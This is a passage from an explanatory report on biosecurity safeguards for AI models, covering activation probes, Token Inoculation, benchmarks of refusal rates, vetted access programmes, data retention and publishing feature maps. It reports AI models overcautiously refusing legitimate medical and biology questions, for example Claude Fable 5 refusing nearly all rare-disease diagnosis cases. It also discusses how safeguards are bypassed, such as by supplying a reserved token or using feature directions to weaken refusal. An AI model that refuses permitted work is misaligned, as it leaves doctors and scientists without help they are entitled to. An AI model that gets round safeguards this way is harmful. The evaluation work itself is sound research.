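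The model also may not be separating the questions by hazard. The training questions came from the WMDP "forget" documents and the virology questions from a different source. Fomin's classifier identified the source of a prompt 96.6% of the time, so an inoculated model might partly be recognising the style of WMDP. A convincing test would need hazardous and harmless questions by the same writers, in the same style.

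### A better probe or a different boundary

The top-K probe is the more practical option for a company that already runs probes. It leaves the model's answers unchanged, adds almost no computation, and lets the company choose a false-positive rate and send doubtful cases to a second classifier. On the biology tests with Llama, it scored 82.2%, compared with 82.4% for the fine-tuned language model. The gains also held in chemistry with Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters.

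Token Inoculation changes what the model refuses, so it could help even without a probe. But refusing a fifth of general biology questions would be unacceptable in a general-purpose assistant. The company would also have to repeat both stages of training to change which material counts as hazardous, whereas it can adjust a probe's threshold in moments.

Like clamping, Token Inoculation is suitable only for models whose weights stay private, because anyone running the model themselves could supply the reserved token. When given the token, Qwen2.5-14B answered 80.4% of WMDP questions correctly, slightly more than before training.

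Both sets of results come from the methods' developers, and there has been little independent replication. Bio-Conv, which provides the best evidence for the top-K probe, is an in-house dataset, so outsiders can't easily check that result. The NAVER team used public questions, so their work is easier to repeat, but those questions are less like the ones scientists ask an assistant. A company could combine the methods by running a top-K probe on an inoculated model. Testing both methods on the same expert conversations would show whether the retraining makes hazardous questions easier for the probe to detect or only changes which ones the model refuses.

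## Refusals of legitimate scientific and medical questions

The NAVER team could count their model's false refusals and also examine the activations behind them. Researchers outside a company usually can't examine a commercial model's activations, so they send it questions and record which ones it answers. Several of these tests in 2026 found that models with safeguards often refused legitimate questions of the kind that doctors and biologists ask.

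### Claude Fable 5 on eight medical benchmarks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as the safeguarded public version of Claude Mythos 5. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested it on 6,845 questions from eight existing benchmarks, alongside two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5. They asked each model each question once and scored the answers against a fixed key. They recorded a refusal if the API reported one or if the reply contained a stock refusal phrase.

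The table shows the six benchmarks on which Fable 5 refused questions. RareBench accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's first suggestion was correct.

| Benchmark | Content | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5 accuracy when it answered | Opus 4.8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 17.4% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 20.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
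| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exams | 12.4% | 66.1% | 52.7% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams with images | 8.0% | 80.2% | 62.3% |
| PathVQA | Images of tissue | 41.5% | 29.3% | 21.6% |
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 99.4% | – | 27.4% |

None of the other three models refused more than 0.4% of the questions on any text benchmark. Their only notable refusals were on a set of radiology questions, of which Opus 4.8 refused 7% and Fable 5 refused none.

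Fable 5 scored 79.7% on MedQA when refusals were counted as wrong answers, the lowest of the four models. It scored 96.6% on the questions it answered, but that isn't strictly comparable with the other models' scores, since they answered nearly all of the questions. However, the questions Fable 5 refused on this exam were mostly not hard for the other models. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 wrongly. The other three models all answered the same 215 of those 258 correctly, and Fable 5 must have refused at least 179 of these.

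Most of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused were about basic science. Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers subjects such as anatomy, physiology and pharmacology, accounted for 92.3% of the refusals but 45.1% of the answered questions. Fable 5 therefore refused about 30% of Step 1 questions and 3% of the rest. Refusals on the specialist exams with images, which were labelled under a separate scheme, also tended to involve basic science. Many of those refused questions described a patient but asked about a mechanism, such as how a drug acts on a receptor. The PathVQA refusals showed no such pattern.

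A safeguard that reacts to laboratory biology vocabulary would produce this result, since a question about antibody structure contains more of it than one about treating a patient. This explanation is only a guess, and it doesn't fit the RareBench results.

### Five explanations for the RareBench refusals

Each RareBench case lists a patient's symptoms, and the model must suggest ten diagnoses. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, each time with an empty reply. Okonkwo and colleagues tested whether the refusals depended on the wording of the prompt, the number of symptoms, any mention of early death, the balance between biological mechanisms and visible symptoms, or the collection the case came from.

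To test the wording, they removed an opening that cast the model as a decision-support system for a specialist. With this neutral prompt, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases, or 90.7%. They concluded that wording was mostly not the cause and that the source of the case was the best predictor:

| Source collection | Cases | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 99.7% |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 85.4% |
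| MME | 40 | 85.0% |
| HMS | 82 | 48.8% |

The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but they can only come from the neutral one. They add up to 1,011 refusals in 1,115 cases, whereas the original prompt produced only seven non-refusals. This correction suggests that the wording matters more than the researchers concluded. With the neutral prompt, Fable 5 answered about half of the HMS cases but only two of the 624 from RAMEDIS. Some of those answers may be due to chance, because the researchers ran the original prompt only once.

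The RAMEDIS cases that the team reviewed were mostly severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria. The HMS cases that Fable 5 answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults, such as lupus. This distinction doesn't fully explain which cases the model refused, since it answered two cases of Marfan syndrome from the same collection and refused a third.

The other explanations are harder to dismiss than the paper suggests. Fable 5 refused 100% of cases that mentioned early death and 98.6% of those that didn't. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude from this that mentioning early death had no effect, but when a model refuses nearly everything, no property of the cases can make much difference to the rate. Comparing refusals under the neutral prompt would have been a better test.

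### Anthropic's classifier and the fallback model

Okonkwo and colleagues say they measured behaviour and can't identify its cause. Anthropic describes a biology and chemistry classifier for Fable 5 that targets dual-use content useful to malicious actors. The researchers argue that either this classifier reacts to material far outside that description or the refusals come from a safeguard Anthropic hasn't described.

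The first possibility seems more likely. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several other independent evaluators also had prompts refused or rerouted, and that classifiers screened prompts before they reached Fable 5. Most of the refusals in the medical study were empty replies, which fits this account. But in 39 of the 305 refusals on the specialist text exam, the model had already written substantial clinical reasoning, so something must have blocked those replies in addition to screening the prompts.

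Anthropic's published trigger rate is consistent with the study. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the classifiers leave more than 95% of sessions unaffected. Like the flag rate in Constitutional Classifiers++, that figure is an average, and the rate among biologists can be much higher. If fewer than one session in twenty concerned biology, the classifiers could flag all of those sessions and still leave more than 95% of sessions unaffected.

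Anthropic's own apps notify users when the system falls back to a weaker model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch. Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of this fallback in their 1,945 refusals, which they considered inconsistent with Anthropic's documentation. But they used the Messages API, which blocks the request by default, according to The Decoder.

If Opus 4.8 had answered the 222 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused, the combined score would have been between 93.8% and 97.2%, instead of 79.7%. On RareBench, Opus 4.8 refused nothing and included the correct disease among its ten suggestions in 56.8% of cases.

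Fallback is therefore a much more useful kind of redirection than a fixed reply or a clamped feature, because the user still gets an answer to the question. Answer quality drops more on difficult questions, such as those in the specialist exams with images, where the stronger model has a larger advantage. Fallback protects against a hazardous request only to the extent that the weaker model lacks the knowledge or has its own safeguards.

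In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had consulted experts, updated the training data and retrained the classifier, which would now trigger on many fewer benign biology requests than at Fable 5's launch. The new version still generally triggers on dual-use research. Anthropic warns on a help page that a large fraction of dual-use questions in virology, toxicology, and drug and molecular design may fall back, and it doesn't recommend Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research.

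On Claude Opus 5, released in July, biology and chemistry questions don't fall back as they do on Fable 5, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in those fields, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. For cybersecurity, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but still triggers more readily than Opus 5. The pattern has evidently changed for biology too, but the medical study predates the August update, so it can't show how many of the exam questions would still get a refusal.

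### Why a refusal rate can misrank models

Exam questions can reveal false refusals, but a model that answered everything would look perfect on them. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes requests with different levels of risk. It contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests, and within each set only the target protein changes. The benign version uses a human protein. The borderline version uses a protein from an organism that needs a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. The dual-use version uses a protein that is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls.

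They sent each of the 141 requests to 19 models five times in May 2026, and other language models classified the replies. They also wrote 15 plainly harmful requests that any well-aligned model should refuse.

To measure how well a model separates the risk levels, they used Youden's J, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate:

J = (share of dual-use requests refused) − (share of benign requests refused)

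The score is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use request and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate, however high that rate is. The last column of the table gives the same score with the plainly harmful requests instead of the dual-use ones.

| Model | All refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J, dual-use | J, plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
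| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100.0% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest refusal rate, but it refused requests about human proteins nearly as often as those about toxins. Ranking models by refusal rate would therefore reward Kimi for refusing ordinary research requests. Grok 4.20, from xAI, ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by J.

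A company can also make a model refuse more without making it safer by this measure. Opus 4.5 already refused all the dual-use requests. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more of the 141 prompts than its predecessors did, and 21 of those concerned human proteins.

The type of task might explain refusals of questions about human proteins, which the names of pathogens can't explain. The four Anthropic models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of a human protein and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues suggest that the safeguards respond to how directly someone could apply the answer, but acknowledge that they didn't rule out a reaction to keywords.

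J has its own weakness in that it doesn't distinguish partial answers from full ones. In the two right-hand columns, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a low J on dual-use requests and the second-highest on plainly harmful ones, because it refused 96% of the harmful requests. The dual-use requests describe legitimate research, so answering them isn't obviously a mistake. Gemini also gave partial answers to 64.3% of the dual-use requests, and these may have left out the hazardous part or only added a warning.

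### Routine work and concealed hazards

Wintermute and colleagues made the hazard much harder to find. Their 61 "Routine" tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words. The 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional requests that read like ordinary laboratory work, with the hazard hidden in an attached file. In one, a model has to examine a protein sequence to discover that the protein is a toxin.

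Sixteen combinations of a model and a harness (the software that lets a model open files and run programs) each attempted all 107 tasks three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Most refusals came from the companies' filters rather than the models. On Routine tasks, GPT-5.5 itself refused only 4% of the time, while a filter blocked it 40% of the time.

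Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals depend more on a request's surface wording than on the underlying biology. They cite a correlation of 0.91 between a combination's refusal rates on Routine and Red-Team tasks. That correlation is weak evidence, because a company with strict safeguards would refuse more of both even if its filter assessed the biology correctly. Nearly every combination also refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team ones, which is stronger evidence, although the study's design encourages this result. The experts wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid obvious warning words, and a filter that reads only the prompt can't detect what is in a file.

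The benchmark shows that models can refuse a request because of alarming words and still answer a hazardous one. To show that wording alone is responsible, it would need two versions of each task that describe the same biology in different words.

The researchers also asked models to judge whether each task should go ahead, hoping that reasoning would do better than a filter. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of Red-Team tasks this way, compared with 13% when they were given the task without being asked to judge it. But GPT-5.5 itself also refused more Routine tasks, reaching 20% in one harness. Being asked about biosecurity may have made the model more likely to refuse tasks in general. Filters also blocked so many attempts that few of the models' decisions were left to compare.

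### BioTIER's three tiers

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, asked experts to sort biological knowledge by risk. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three tiers:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on a narrow range of the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse for general users.
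- Biomedical DURC, or dual-use research of concern, has 149 prompts on work with notable potential for misuse. A model should refuse these for the public but could answer them for verified scientists.
- Related Biology has 144 prompts that a model should always answer. Sixty of them are harmless questions close to dangerous subjects, such as how epidemics spread.

The team ran each prompt ten times on 52 models from ten companies. The rate of correct refusals in the two upper tiers ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%.

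The models' false refusals were concentrated among borderline prompts, which are harmless questions about dangerous subjects. Sonnet 4.6 refused the equivalent of about 34 harmless prompts. If all of them were among the 60 borderline prompts, it refused more than half of those and none of the harmless questions about the rest of biology.

Results from a test like this go out of date quickly. The team retested four models in July, a few weeks or months after the first test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of correct refusals had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Opus 4.8's rate hardly changed. No model's score on the harmless prompts changed by more than about two points, so Gemini became much more cautious with little measured effect on harmless requests. However, the harmless prompts are mostly short and conceptual, so the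 test may miss the effect on people who need detailed help with laboratory work.

The results for GPT-5.5 suggest how large that omission could be. It answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless prompts, but refused 58% of RefusalBench's benign protein designs and, counting the filter, 44% of the Routine tasks. A company could therefore report that a model almost never refuses legitimate biology requests, or that it often does, depending on which benchmark it used.

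### What a refusal reveals about its cause

These tests are good at measuring how refusals affect users. If Fable 5 refuses a list of symptoms that a hospital sends through the API, the hospital gets no answer, whether a probe, a text classifier or the model's own training caused the refusal. However, the measured refusal rates apply to the benchmark's questions, and a hospital's own mix of questions could produce a very different rate.

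Outsiders can sometimes tell whether the model or a separate filter refused a request, because an API may report that a filter stopped the reply. In BioTIER, filters caused none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals in the first run and almost all in the second, which suggests that Google had added or changed a filter outside the model. In RefusalBench, 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals cited safety policy. In a follow-up test, changing the models' general instructions moved refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for the three models from other companies. This also suggests a filter that works largely independently of those instructions.

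A report that a filter acted doesn't show whether the filter used the text or the model's activations, let alone which feature or training example led it to act. When the model refuses, a user can't tell whether it classified the request as harmful or had merely learned to refuse similar ones. Zhao and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities in open models by measuring and changing the activations, but only Anthropic could do the equivalent for Fable 5.

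### Who decides that a question is legitimate

A false-refusal rate also depends on which questions the benchmark counts as legitimate, and the four studies use different rules. Okonkwo and colleagues go by the source of the question, since medical exams and diagnostic cases are meant for doctors. Weidener and colleagues classify the target protein by official lists and database labels. Wintermute and colleagues look for a publication in which the task would have been relevant. Marshall and colleagues rely on agreement among experts.

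Designing a protein that binds to a toxin is a common step towards a treatment, but evaluations differ in how they score a refusal to help with it. RefusalBench includes a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin and puts it in the dual-use tier because of the target, so a refusal improves the model's J score. Wintermute and colleagues include a similar request for a cobra venom toxin but label it Routine because it resembles published work on antivenom, so a refusal counts against the model.

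Whether a benchmark counts dual-use requests as legitimate can change the sign of a model's J. Suppose a model refuses all nine of RefusalBench's dual-use requests for binding proteins and answers everything else. It has refused 9 of 47 dual-use requests and no benign ones, so its J is 0.19. If a publication supported each of the nine and the benchmark counted them as legitimate, the model would have refused 9 of 56 legitimate requests and none of the 38 remaining dual-use ones. The same behavior would then give a J of −0.16.

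Anyone can apply the official lists and get the same answer, but the lists classify the organism or toxin, not what the scientist wants to do with it. A publication shows that the work has a legitimate use, but not that the answer is safe to give to everyone. Expert reviewers can consider both the scientist's purpose and the safety of the answer, but their ratings depend on their judgement and on whom they imagine asking. BioTIER's middle tier explicitly depends on who is asking. Under Marshall and colleagues' own recommendations, a model that refused everything in the top tier and answered everything else would suit verified scientists, but it would score only 62.6% on the prompts they want a public model to refuse.

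## Intent, access rules and the dual use of a feature map

Whether a model should answer the questions in BioTIER's middle tier depends on who is asking. A probe alone can't make that distinction, because the same text produces the same activations whoever sends it.

### Ten thousand people with the same question

A detector's verdict on a request is the result of two functions. The model computes an activation from the text, and the detector computes a verdict from the activation:

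h = f(text)

verdict = g(h) = g(f(text))

"Text" here means everything the model receives, including earlier turns, attached files and the developer's instructions. The formula has no term for the sender, so two people who send identical text will get the same verdict, even if a developer improves g or reads activations from more layers. Their replies may differ because a model generates words partly at random, but that randomness doesn't depend on who is asking.

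If 9,999 students and one attacker send the same question about a pathogen, a developer can answer everyone, refuse everyone or refuse some at random.

| Rule | Students refused | Chance of refusing the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0 | 0% |
| Refuse half at random | about 5,000 | 50% |
| Refuse everyone | 9,999 | 100% |

The true-positive rate equals the false-positive rate in every row, so Youden's J is always 0. No amount of training data would change this.

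The developer still has to choose a rule, and the choice depends on the stakes. Let q be the share of attackers among the people asking, B the benefit of answering one legitimate user, and C the expected harm of answering one attacker. Refusing everyone is better when

q × C > (1 − q) × B

With one attacker in 10,000, refusing is better if C is more than 9,999 times B. C could easily be that large for an answer that would bring someone much closer to a biological weapon, but it surely isn't for an answer about washing hands. C should include only the harm that the answer adds, since an attacker who could find the same information in a textbook gains little from the model. Anthropic uses the term "uplift" for this added help, which a malicious actor couldn't have got from other sources, such as a search engine.

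### Evidence from longer conversations

The argument is exact only when the text is identical. Students and attackers will often write different things, and a detector can use the differences as evidence. Bayes' rule gives the effect:

odds after = odds before × P(text | attacker) / P(text | student)

In the example, the odds that a given person is the attacker start at 1 to 9,999. Suppose each follow-up question is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from a student, independently of the others. After four such questions the odds are 81 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.8%. After nine they are 19,683 to 9,999, or about 66%. Because attackers are so rare, identifying one takes either strong evidence or a long conversation in which weaker evidence accumulates.

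Wintermute and colleagues expect harmful uses of AI agents to take many turns, alternating with results from a physical laboratory, much as beneficial uses do. There may therefore often be a long record to examine. But Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If they succeed, a scientist would be about as likely as an attacker to ask each question, so the questions barely change the odds that the user is an attacker. Detecting intent from text will probably work better on careless attackers than on the most capable ones.

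Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal processing changed when users stated a harmful purpose, so a model can clearly represent stated intent. It could also represent a user's claim to be a vaccine researcher, but its activations wouldn't show whether the claim was true.

### Judging the answer instead

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by judging how hazardous the answer is, as OpenAI does in its safe-completion training. If the answer is harmless, the model can give it to all 10,000 people, including the attacker. The developer estimates C in the inequality instead of trying to identify the attacker. This works for most questions about biology, so the identical-text argument is less damaging than it first appears.

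It doesn't work when B and C are both large. Anthropic gives two examples of research in which the beneficial step is also the dangerous one. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Even a detector that perfectly assessed the answer to a question about such work would not settle whether to give it.

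Anthropic's classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks dual-use biology of this kind, along with a "safety margin" of content that is very likely benign. At launch, the margin was so wide that almost all biology queries were blocked. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that it had done this intentionally, so that people in other fields could use the model sooner. The wide margin probably explains many of the refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues recorded on medical exams. An update that month narrowed the margin and, in Anthropic's tests, reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%.

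More accurate classifiers can keep narrowing the margin, but they can't help with the dual-use questions themselves, because the classifier already recognises those correctly. Answering more of the scientists who ask them requires information from another source.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

A company can verify facts about its users before they type anything. If u is such a fact, such as employment at an approved laboratory, the verdict becomes g(h, u), so two people who send identical text can get different answers.

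Vetting works by reducing q, the share of attackers. Suppose it lowers that share from one in 10,000 to one in a million. Answering would then be worthwhile for harms up to about 100 times as large. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real shares, but the example shows why a company could reasonably answer a question for one group and refuse it for another without detecting anyone's intent.

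Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Fable is available to the public with strict safeguards, and Mythos is available to vetted users with looser ones. When Anthropic launched both in June 2026, it had lifted only the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It also planned to give a small number of researchers the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed.

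The programme that followed was more cautious. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, describes a Life Sciences Verification Program whose members get Mythos 5.1. The model still has limits on biology, but they are adapted to professional research, and its safeguards in other fields are unchanged. When an unvetted user asks Fable 5.1 the same biology question as a member, the question goes to one of Anthropic's Opus models.

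Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by then, in partnership with the US government, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply for the newest version through the same programme. That page also includes scores that roughly indicate how much the public safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. As with flag rates, the difference could be large for virologists even though the average is small.

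OpenAI has two levels of access for biologists. The terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* cover OpenAI's mainline models. Applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for their organisation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public-health work, biosafety and supervised scientific education.

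OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, to selected enterprise customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserved access for organisations that work on improving human health, do legitimate research and maintain strong security and governance controls. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another programme, which gives selected institutions a less restricted version of OpenAI's services. OpenAI concedes there that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

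### What vetting can't establish

A person's employer and research plan are evidence about their intent, but they don't prove it. An approved laboratory could employ someone who wants to cause harm, or a thief could steal a researcher's login. OpenAI evidently anticipates the first risk, since its terms ask customers to attest to controls such as periodic access reviews and a named person responsible for insider threats. Customers must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

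Vetting also leaves out many people with good reasons to ask. Suppose 500 of the 9,999 students attend a university with approved access. They get an answer, while the other 9,499 are treated exactly like the attacker. Independent researchers and small laboratories may struggle to meet requirements written for institutions, and researchers outside the United States couldn't use Mythos 5.1 at first, whatever their credentials. If a refused question goes to a weaker model, as it does with Fable, this exclusion harms them less than a plain refusal would.

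### Who sets the threshold

The companies set most of the access rules. Anthropic wrote the rules that its biology classifier learned from, and rewrote them in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's terms allow it to suspend a customer's access at its sole discretion and without a refund. The US government has some influence over who gets the strongest models, since Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations only after the government approved it. But neither that approval nor the partnership on biology access shows that the government decides which biology questions the public version may answer.

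Wintermute and colleagues argue that no technical result can determine the right threshold, because the acceptable level of dual-use risk depends on human values. They think a consumer assistant should meet a different standard from a restricted platform for verified scientists. Because refusal rates on their routine tasks vary widely, they infer that providers have not agreed on how much research value to give up for safety. They also note that a model refusing these tasks is stricter than the journals that published the original work.

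The spread is good evidence that users get very different treatment, but weaker evidence that the companies disagree about values. Two companies might want to refuse the same requests but have detectors that make different mistakes. A company with a more capable model also has reason to refuse more, because C is larger when the model could help an attacker more. Anthropic applies looser biology safeguards to Opus 5 than to Fable 5 for this reason. The rules each company gives its classifiers would be better evidence, since they would help distinguish deliberate refusals from detection errors.

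### Keeping conversations to look for patterns

One conversation may contain too little evidence of intent, but a company can look for patterns across many if it keeps them. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including business customers' traffic. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, is that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that sophisticated misuse can extend over several sessions and accounts, and that stolen credentials are hard to notice without a record of normal behaviour.

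Anthropic promised not to train new models on this data, to log every time a person views it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It can keep conversations longer for a safety investigation or to meet a legal obligation.

These protections matter most to people who have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example of a system that flags 500 exchanges in a million, 490 were harmless. If a person reviewed every flag, nearly everything they read would be harmless, and much of it could be unpublished research or medical information. Reviewers would most often read the conversations of scientists whose work resembles hazardous work. A company could store only the probe's scores and discard the text, which would expose far less, but then a reviewer couldn't tell a mistaken flag from a correct one. Anthropic also wants to use the retained text to find and reduce false positives.

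Business customers objected strongly to Anthropic's data retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of them. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer keep the stored data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a moving window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities, and send any flags to the customer's staff. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. According to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

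CX Today's headline overstates the change. In November, the default minimum retention period was still 30 days, and eligible customers had only a temporary exemption until the new system was ready. Anthropic says the exemption for Mythos 5.2 applied to customers in its cybersecurity programme, so vetted biologists apparently had to accept retention in the meantime. The new system is for enterprises, so it doesn't help a student with a personal account.

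Letting customers review their own flags should work well against a stolen login or a rogue employee, because the employer wants to catch both. It would work poorly if the organisation itself were the problem. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and a laboratory working for such a state would ignore its flags. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still screen all traffic, but any further defence against such a customer would depend heavily on the initial vetting.

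Outsiders cannot easily judge how much misuse this monitoring finds. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* mentions that Anthropic reported examples in which its systems could have been used to help develop biological weapons, and that the report met with some scepticism. Seeing the conversations would help settle the matter, but publishing them could expose users' private information and perhaps hazardous material.

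### Publishing a map of the features

Interpretability research, like the monitoring of users, creates sensitive information. A map of a model's features would list what each one appears to represent and its direction in activation space. Knowing which features govern refusal could help a developer strengthen refusal, but it could also help someone who holds the model's weights weaken it.

The risk of publishing a feature map depends on who has the model's weights. Members of the public can send text to a closed model such as Claude, but they can't read or change its activations, so they can't use the feature directions in a published map. With an open model, anyone can use them. They could also make their own map using published methods, so withholding an existing one would do little more than delay misuse, and it would delay researchers trying to improve the model's safeguards by the same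 amount.

A closed model is protected only while its weights stay private, and Token Inoculation depends on the same assumption. If someone stole the weights, a map published years earlier would become useful to them, and the company couldn't withdraw it. That is a reason for caution, although a group able to steal and run a frontier model could probably make its own map.

What a developer publishes also matters. Templeton and colleagues released labels, identification numbers and example texts for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model, including the one labelled "Developing biological weapons". They left out the model's size and the units on some graphs for safety and competitive reasons. A reader can learn from a label and a number that a feature exists, but not its direction. This seems a sensible limit for a general research paper, since most of the scientific value is in the labels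 and examples.

The case for publishing labels is that other people can find mistakes in them. Inspection exposed the misleading label on Gemma's "death" feature and the formatting cue in Anthropic's bioweapons classifier, and an outside biologist might notice other errors that an AI company would miss. Publishing them could also help outsiders work out why false refusals happen.

The case for withholding is strongest for features that a deployed classifier relies on. A list of what the classifier detects would give some indication of what it misses, even for closed models. The example texts could also become a problem, because a larger dictionary might have much narrower features whose strongest examples include hazardous technical passages.

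Biosecurity researchers already share material like this selectively. Wintermute and colleagues released two of their 107 tasks and restricted access to the full set. A developer could similarly publish the labels of general features and show only vetted reviewers the features used in its classifiers, with their examples. The reviewers would need some independence, because a company that chooses them itself could pick people who are unlikely to criticise its safeguards.
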